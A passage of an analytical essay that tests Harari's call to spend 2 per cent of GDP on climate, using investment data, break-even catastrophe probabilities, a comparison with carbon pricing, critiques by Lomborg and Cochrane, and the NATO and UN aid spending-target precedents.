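The Cambridge range gives Harari less support than it appears to, because it refers to a weaker limit and a longer period. It also seems to leave out much of what others count as climate investment. The Cambridge report calls for spending on emissions cuts to rise ninefold by 2050. Abraham and colleagues put such spending at $1.9 trillion in 2024, and nine times that would be about 7 per cent of GDP in 2050, far above the Cambridge range of 1 to 2 per cent. The Cambridge report must therefore start from a much narrower count, probably of extra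 costs.

The estimated benefit is large. Warming of 3 °C would reduce cumulative output by 15 to 34 per cent, compared with 2 to 4 per cent at 2 °C. These estimates are towards the upper end of those in recent research, and much of the claimed tenfold return depends on them.

World climate investment was $1 trillion in 2020, or 1.2 per cent of GDP. Abraham and colleagues' preliminary count for 2025 is about $2.06 trillion, or roughly 1.8 per cent. Harari's proposal would have required about 3.2 per cent by now, some $3.7 trillion, so the world has made less than a third of the increase he asked for. Annual growth slowed from 30 per cent in 2021 to 6 per cent in 2024 and about 2.5 per cent in 2025. Reaching the target of $6.2 trillion by 2035 would take growth of almost 12 per cent a year. That target is uncertain, since the Climate Policy Initiative combines 19 sources to estimate investment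 needs and advises readers to treat the results as a guide to scale.

*World Energy Investment 2026* (IEA, 2026) gives a similar total for clean energy, $2.2 trillion in 2026, compared with $1.2 trillion for oil, gas and coal. In 2023 the IEA estimated that clean energy spending would have to reach $4.5 trillion a year by the early 2030s to hold warming to 1.5 °C (Kamel, 2023, *Net zero achievable by 2050 but more investment and renewable capacity needed*).

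Savings on fuel offset some of the spending. The IEA calculates that a decade of investment in renewables, nuclear power, efficiency and electrification saved China, India, the European Union, Southeast Asia, and Japan and Korea about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025. But part of that saving is a loss to the countries that would have sold the fuel, so the $260 billion figure overstates the gain to the world.

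### What probability would justify it?

Harari gives no odds, but we can work out how likely a catastrophe has to be for the payment to make sense. Let s be the share of consumption that society gives up and L the share that would survive the catastrophe. If the payment removes the risk entirely, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds

p = [(1−s)^(1−η) − 1] / [L^(1−η) − 1]

With s = 0.02, L = 0.5 and η = 2, the numerator is 1/0.98 − 1, or 0.0204, and the denominator is 2 − 1, so the chance of catastrophe must exceed 2.0 per cent for the spending to be worthwhile. The threshold is 0.9 per cent at η = 4, and 4 per cent if the decision is based on expected value. The table also covers policies that remove only part of the risk, and milder and more severe catastrophes.

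| What 2% of consumption buys | Expected value | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all of a risk of losing half of consumption | 4% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Removes half of that risk | 7.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Removes a quarter of it | 15% | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| Removes a tenth of it | 34% | 25% | 20% |
| Removes all of a risk of losing a fifth of consumption | 10% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Removes all of a risk of losing nine-tenths | 2.2% | 0.23% | 0.006% |

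With η = 2 or 4, the threshold probability rises faster than the policy's effectiveness falls, because society still pays if the catastrophe strikes anyway, which is when each dollar matters most. At η = 4, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify the payment if the money removes less than about 7 per cent of the danger.

Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, refitted to the IPCC's 2021 range, implies about a 2 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 6 °C of warming or more. If 6 °C halves consumption, that chance is right at the threshold for η = 2, but only if the policy removes the whole risk. Harari's figure is a share of GDP, however, and 2 per cent of GDP is 2.8 per cent of consumption, which raises the thresholds for removing the whole risk to 5.6, 2.9 and 1.3 per cent.

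Two other considerations matter at least as much. Cutting emissions also prevents ordinary damage, so the risk of catastrophe does not have to justify the whole cost. If avoiding ordinary damage is worth 1 per cent of consumption and the policy costs 2 per cent, the threshold probability at η = 2 falls to about 1 per cent. A delay before the catastrophe raises the threshold. Suppose society pays 2 per cent of consumption for thirty years to prevent a catastrophe that would halve consumption from year 100 onwards, and incomes would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year for ever. With η = 2 and Stern's time preference of 0.1 per cent, the policy is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 7.8 per cent. With Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent, the chance must exceed 44 per cent.

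A chance of losing half of consumption in the distant future does not by itself justify spending 2 per cent of GDP, unless that chance is much higher than most scientists think. If the loss were nine-tenths, the chance needed to justify the spending would fall from 7.8 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Anyone who defends Harari's figure has to believe that the ordinary damage is substantial, that the worst case is far worse than a loss of half, or that the net cost is well below 2 per cent because the investment pays much of it back. The claim about net cost is the easiest of the three to support.

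### Is a share of GDP the right target?

A spending target measures money rather than results. The IEA estimates that the energy investments planned for 2026 would cost nearly twice as much without the cost reductions of the past ten years. Abraham and colleagues cite an International Renewable Energy Agency figure that electricity from new solar plants became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2024. A government could therefore miss a spending target because its policy was going well, or meet one because prices had risen. Part of the recent growth in spending on electricity grids reflects higher prices for transformers and cables.

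The cost per tonne of emissions avoided is a better guide to what the money achieves. At $50 a tonne, $2 trillion a year would stop all global carbon dioxide emissions, but at $200 it would stop only a quarter. Many economists would prefer to set a price on carbon and let that determine the share of GDP spent. The median recommendation in the Reuters poll was at least $100 a tonne. If that price halved emissions, and the cost per tonne of the cuts rose evenly from zero to $100, the cuts would cost $1 trillion a year, less than 1 per cent of GDP.

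Defenders of a spending target can reply that a carbon price high enough to meet the Paris limits is very hard to pass, and that research and power lines bring benefits long after governments fund them. These are good reasons for some public spending, but not for 2 per cent of GDP in particular.

#### Other uses for the money

Bjørn Lomborg argues in *What climate spending really costs the world*, a 2025 column in the *Inquirer*, that pensions, health, education and defence could easily need another 3 to 6 per cent of GDP. He cites estimates that 3 °C of warming would cost 1.9 to 3.1 per cent of GDP. He puts the cost of net zero at $15 trillion to $37 trillion a year throughout the century, or 15 to 37 per cent of today's GDP. He would rather spend the money on innovation.

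The comparison with today's GDP exaggerates the burden. Lomborg expects the average person to be 4.5 times as rich by 2100, and his range is about 6 to 16 per cent of average output over the century. That is still several times the IPCC's estimate, and his damage figures come from a literature that newer studies have mostly revised upwards. Most economists in a survey reported by Common Dreams (2021) also disagree with him. Sixty-six per cent thought the benefits of net zero by 2050 were likely to outweigh the costs, and 12 per cent did not. But he is right that climate spending competes with other needs, because a government that borrows or taxes to pay for power lines can't spend the same money on hospitals.

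The economist John Cochrane makes the same point in *How much does climate change actually affect GDP* (2021). If warming lowers GDP by 5 to 10 per cent in 2100, he writes, people then will be about as well off as they would have been in 2095 without it. He accepts that a real chance of collapse would make such figures irrelevant, but he asks why climate should come before nuclear war or pandemics. Spending $10 trillion on every poorly understood danger would leave no money for anything else, so someone has to estimate how likely each danger is, how much damage it would do and what effect the policy would have.

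Martin and Pindyck's work on competing catastrophes supports Cochrane's point that threats need to be compared. Fisher and Le reply that preventing pandemics or nuclear terrorism would cost only a small fraction of GDP, so spending on them could hardly crowd out climate policy, though they admit they know little about what prevention would achieve. Cochrane's demand for numbers is reasonable, and break-even probabilities partly meet it, since it is easier to judge whether a chance exceeds 2 per cent than to say exactly what it is. His position is also closer to Harari's than it sounds, as he would not object to a programme of a few hundred billion dollars a year, a few tenths of a per cent of GDP.

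#### The case for a simple figure

Harari meant the figure mainly to serve a political purpose. Governments already had a single number for the goal, 1.5 °C, and he wanted a single number for the means. He compared it with what governments had committed to other purposes. The world spent 2.4 per cent of GDP on its armed forces in 2020, and in the first nine months of that year governments announced Covid-19 measures worth nearly 14 per cent. These comparisons show that 2 per cent is affordable, but not that it is the right amount.

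Defence offers the best precedent. In 2014 NATO members agreed to move towards spending 2 per cent of GDP on their armed forces. Only three were spending that much at the time, but by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to do so. A common definition of defence spending and yearly published results made it easy to see who was behind, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to raise spending than the target did. Foreign aid is a less encouraging precedent. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of 0.7 per cent of national income, and only a handful have ever met it.

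A climate target would be harder to check than either, because most of the spending is private. Households invested $332 billion in 2024, largely in things like electric cars and heat pumps. A government that counted the full price of every electric car could report great progress while paying for very little. A world average also leaves open who pays. Advanced economies and China receive about 80 per cent of climate investment, and the least developed countries received $36 billion in 2024, under 2 per cent of the total. If every country spent 2 per cent of its GDP, the poorest would still have the least to spend, although avoiding a tonne of emissions there does as much good as avoiding one anywhere else.
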